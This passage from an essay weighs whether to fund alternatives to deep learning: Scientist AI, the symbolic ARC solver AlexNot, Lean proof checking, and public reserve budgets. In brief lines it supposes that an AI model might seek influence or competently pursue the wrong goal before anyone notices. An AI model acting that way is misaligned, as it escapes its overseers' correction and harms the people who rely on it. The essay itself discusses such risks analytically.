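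Standard neural networks are bad at continual learning because learning something new tends to erase what they learned before. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Oak Lab's two founders, Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". The proposed cure draws on continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network stays able to learn. If it works, the result will be a repaired form of deep learning.

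### An AI without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of the Canadian neural network programme, proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would not pursue goals in the world. One part would generate possible explanations of the evidence, and another would use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

Such a system could check the plans of other AI systems. Suppose it assigns a 70 percent probability to one explanation of the evidence and 30 percent to another. A proposed action has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm if the first explanation is true and a 20 percent chance if the second is. The overall chance is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20, or 6.7 percent. If the limit on risk is 5 percent, the system blocks the action, whereas a system that considered only the most likely explanation would allow it.

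Bengio's non-profit organisation LawZero started in 2025 with about $30 million, roughly 3 percent of what AMI raised. Scientist AI began as a research plan and still relies on large neural networks. The important difference is what developers train the system to do. A model that isn't rewarded for influencing events has less incentive to seek influence, though gaps in its training data could still affect its probability estimates, as they do in other models.

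### A program without a neural network

Only one of these alternatives uses no deep learning. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a symbolic program called AlexNot to solve the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 test. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance, and a few pairs are far too little data for ordinary deep learning.

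AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, because shorter programs are more likely to capture the rule. For example, a row of 100 alternating squares could be written as a list of 100 colours or as a single instruction to alternate black and white, but only the instruction also works for a longer row. AlexNot varies its most promising programs and keeps the best, with help from pattern detectors for basic ideas like counting and movement. People can read every program it produces.

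AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor for each. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 a puzzle, or less than one cent for 240 puzzles. They then combined AlexNot with the neural network system that had won the previous year's contest, and the combined system scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. The contest limits computing power, so these scores don't show how AlexNot compares with the largest language models.

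Case and Danger report that the pair did better than either system alone, so AlexNot must have solved some puzzles that the neural network missed. Littlewood and Miller's model requires this kind of evidence, which studies of language models alone can't provide. However, the result covers only one type of puzzle. Case and Danger don't want AI to return to purely symbolic methods, and they wrote the code with help from Anthropic's Claude.

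### How much disparity the alternatives offer

| Alternative | Trained by backpropagation? | Main hardware | Learns mainly from | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State space and text diffusion models | Yes | GPUs | The same text as other language models | On sale |
| World models | Yes | GPUs | Images, video and actions | Research and demonstrations |
| Learning mainly by trial and error | Yes, or a modified form | GPUs | Its own experience | Strong in games |
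| Scientist AI | Yes | GPUs | Existing text and observations | Early research |
| AlexNot | No | Ordinary processors | A few examples and built-in concepts | Works on puzzles |

These alternatives differ a fair amount in their data and training goals, but little in their basic method. A flaw that came from imitating human text might not affect a world model. One that came from backpropagation, or from the difficulty of predicting how a neural network will behave in a new situation, would probably affect every approach in the table except the last.

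Kerry and Mishra (2025) are more optimistic in *The myth of the monolith*. They catalogued more than 20,000 AI tasks and point to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. These systems would keep working if language models became unusable because of a problem specific to them. But Kerry and Mishra acknowledge that neural networks in all these fields share backpropagation and other building blocks. They also report that general-purpose tools are replacing specialised ones in areas including fraud detection and medical imaging, so some of this variety is already disappearing.

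### The bitter lesson

There is a strong argument for concentrating on one approach, and the best-known version is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computing power win in the end, "by a large margin". He argues that researchers keep missing this because they plan as if computing power were fixed, when it becomes vastly cheaper over a slightly longer period than a typical research project.

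Suppose a system full of expert knowledge scores 70 on a test and gains nothing from more computing power. A general method scores 50 but gains 5 points each time computing power doubles, which happens every two years. After three years, when the researchers' grant runs out, the general method is still well behind. It catches up after eight years and then keeps improving.

Sutton adds that researchers shouldn't build in their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry, because the world is too complex for those ideas. He writes in the excerpt in *The bitter lesson of AI research* that they should build in "only the meta-methods" that can find this complexity. AlexNot's hand-written pattern detectors go against this advice.

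Deep learning's history since 2012 fits the lesson well. If the lesson holds, much of the money spent on symbolic alternatives will go to systems that general methods soon overtake. Dividing the best researchers among five approaches would also slow progress on the one that works.

Sara Hooker's hardware lottery is a partial answer, because an approach that doesn't seem to scale may just lack a suitable chip. But the general trend Sutton describes began long before anyone designed chips for neural networks.

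The lesson also doesn't imply that language models are the last general method. Sutton now estimates that they amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and he founded Oak Lab to pursue the rest. Researchers at DeepMind have strong reasons to bet on scale, but the DeepMind paper *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists shifts to a new technological paradigm among four routes to superintelligence. The others are larger models, better coordination between AI agents, and AI that improves itself.

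### Which of the critics' limits have lasted

Critics of deep learning have often argued for diversity by listing things deep learning could not do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that it needed too much data, struggled with reasoning and was hard to trust. He has long recommended combining it with symbolic methods. In 2023 the philosopher David Danks told the science writer Bennie Mols that deep learning was bad at symbolic reasoning, planning and settling conflicts between agents with different values. He had tried class assignments on ChatGPT, and it did very badly at drawing conclusions and building arguments.

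Two years later, a larger group made similar points in a report on the future of AI research published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which has a chapter on the diversity of approaches. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel of 24 researchers found that current systems had trouble with long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events.

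| Predicted limit | Named by | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | Marcus, Danks | Overtaken |
| Long-term planning | Danks, AAAI's panel | Overtaken in mathematics and much of software |
| Understanding the physical world | AAAI's panel | Narrowing |
| Continuous learning | AAAI's panel | Still a limit of standard models |
| Need for huge amounts of data | Marcus | Still true |
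| Trust and conflicting values | Marcus, Danks | Unsolved |

The clearest refutation of the claim about reasoning comes from mathematics. An OpenAI system has proved a major result in Yang-Mills theory, which describes the forces inside atomic nuclei. The proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026). Producing such a proof requires planning and keeping track of a very long argument. In software, more than half of the AI-written programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment passed a million tests without an error.

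Language models still need large amounts of data. Balestriero and LeCun note that models with about 70 billion connections learned from 15 to 18 trillion pieces of text, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Trust also remains a problem, as the work on reward-seeking suggests. The dominant approach may provide part of the answer for AI in the physical world. Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, told the Associated Press that some of the advances behind chatbots can also help to build a robot's brain.

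The limits that still hold matter more to the resilience argument than those that have been refuted. People will not give important work to a technology that obviously can't reason, but one that reasons very well and sometimes pursues the wrong goal is more likely to become dominant before anyone finds the defect.

The AAAI panel also surveyed 475 people, and 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67 percent of the respondents were academics and only 19 percent worked in companies. They answered before the results of 2026, and some might now answer differently.

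The question covered all current approaches, so a sceptical answer did not imply support for symbolic AI or world models. It is also hard to say what would prove the 76 percent wrong, because developers have not relied on scale alone. They have also added reinforcement learning and given language models tools, including one from the symbolic tradition.

### Lean and the return of symbolic methods

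Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Microsoft Research started in 2013, contains no neural network. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and the program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, the writer states that the first number is 2 × k and the second is 2 × m, and then that their sum is 2 × (k + m). Lean accepts the last step only if the rules of arithmetic justify it.

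Formal proofs take people a lot of work to write, and language models have greatly reduced that work. A model can propose a proof, read Lean's error messages and try again until Lean accepts it. Developers can also use Lean as the grader in reinforcement learning, where it is far less likely to accept a flawed proof than a human reader or another language model.

In a hypothetical case, a language model writes 1,000 proofs and 100 are wrong. A second language model that misses 43 percent of the errors, as in the earlier example with easy and hard questions, would accept 43 wrong proofs. Lean should accept none, provided that the theorem as stated means what people think it means.

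Lean can establish that OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof is valid, but only someone who knows the physics can tell whether the formal statement captures the original problem. OpenAI appointed physicists to examine the Lean version, and they affirmed it, although OpenAI has not released the written version.

Klinger and colleagues gave AlphaGo as their example of recombination, but Lean is a better one. Like the lithium-ion battery, Lean survived because it had its own users, in this case mathematicians and programmers who wanted certainty. Its makers did not develop it as insurance against the failure of deep learning, but a good checker already existed when language models became able to write formal proofs.

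Lean complements language models but cannot replace them. If every language model became unusable tomorrow, Lean could still check proofs, but people would have to go back to writing the proofs themselves. It also cannot check a summary of a patient's notes, because nobody can state in formal logic everything that makes a summary good.

### Paying for a reserve

Private investors have put more than $2 billion into AMI and Ineffable, which weakens the premise that markets will not maintain alternatives. But they invested because they hope one of these companies will win. They have no reason to keep a second-best technology going for everyone else's protection, and they can leave as soon as it looks unlikely to pay. Both companies also need GPUs and deep learning, so the approaches most different from large language models have attracted the least money.

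Danks thinks public funders should support what companies don't want to do. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger offer a fuller programme:

- Funders should look for projects outside deep learning, and be patient when they fail.
- Universities need more public money, computers and data, so that their researchers depend less on companies.
- New tests should measure qualities that deep learning lacks, such as low energy use.
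- Governments can commission AI for neglected fields, where deep learning may suit the problem less well.
- Regulators can make developers pay for harm such as pollution, which would make cleaner methods more competitive.

New tests are probably the cheapest of these. ARC-AGI-2 gives each solver only a few examples, and the contest limits the solver's computing power, so two people with a symbolic program could produce a notable result. That result would have gone unnoticed on a test that rewarded only the highest score, regardless of computing costs.

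If a government buys a large cluster of GPUs to diversify AI research, most applicants will still use it for deep learning, because GPUs are best suited to that. To support alternatives, the government would have to reserve time for them and also buy some ordinary processors or experimental chips.

Governments have already tried versions of these ideas. In 2018 DARPA announced more than $2 billion over five years for AI Next, which aimed to move beyond hand-written rules and statistical learning to systems that could reason in context. In 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computers and data for academics. A smaller pilot began in 2024, and companies donated some of the computing. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to combine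 AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

| Funder or recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | AI Next | Over $2 billion in five years |
| American task force | Public computing and data (proposal) | $2.6 billion in six years |
| ARIA | Safeguarded AI | £59 million |
| LawZero | Scientist AI | About $30 million at its start |
| AMI | World models | $1.03 billion |
| Ineffable | Learning by trial and error | $1.1 billion |

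The two American programmes each come to roughly $400 million a year, and much of that would support deep learning. Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, by Koch and Peterson's count, and the sums have grown since. Anthropic had $134 billion in cash when it filed to go public, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*. Governments are unlikely to match these sums, but they don't need to in order to maintain a reserve.

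The cost of a minimal reserve depends on what it should be able to do. If the aim is only to preserve the knowledge, each approach might need 200 researchers in about ten groups, enough to learn from one another, as Kortum's argument requires. At $500,000 a year per researcher, including modest computing, one approach would cost $100 million a year and four would cost $400 million. The cost of all four is 2 percent of what the three companies spent in 2022. AMI's first funding round would pay for one approach for ten years.

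Two hundred people may be more than necessary. The first summer school of Canada's neural network programme had 28 participants. Sutton moved to the University of Alberta in 2003, when few people wanted to fund AI, and taught several leaders of reinforcement learning there, including Silver. Since investors already support world models and learning by trial and error, a government could start by funding symbolic methods and Scientist AI, at about $200 million a year, and fund the others if their investors lose interest.

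This would not buy a ready substitute, because nobody would know whether the alternatives worked at full size, and the AI industry would need years to find out after a failure. If researchers also trained one large system for each of the four approaches every two years, at $1 billion per system, the reserve would cost $2.4 billion a year, or 12 percent of what the three companies spent in 2022. The cancelled F136 engine would have added about the same proportion to the lifetime cost of the F-35's engines. The $2.4 billion would be a much smaller share of the industry's spending in 2026.
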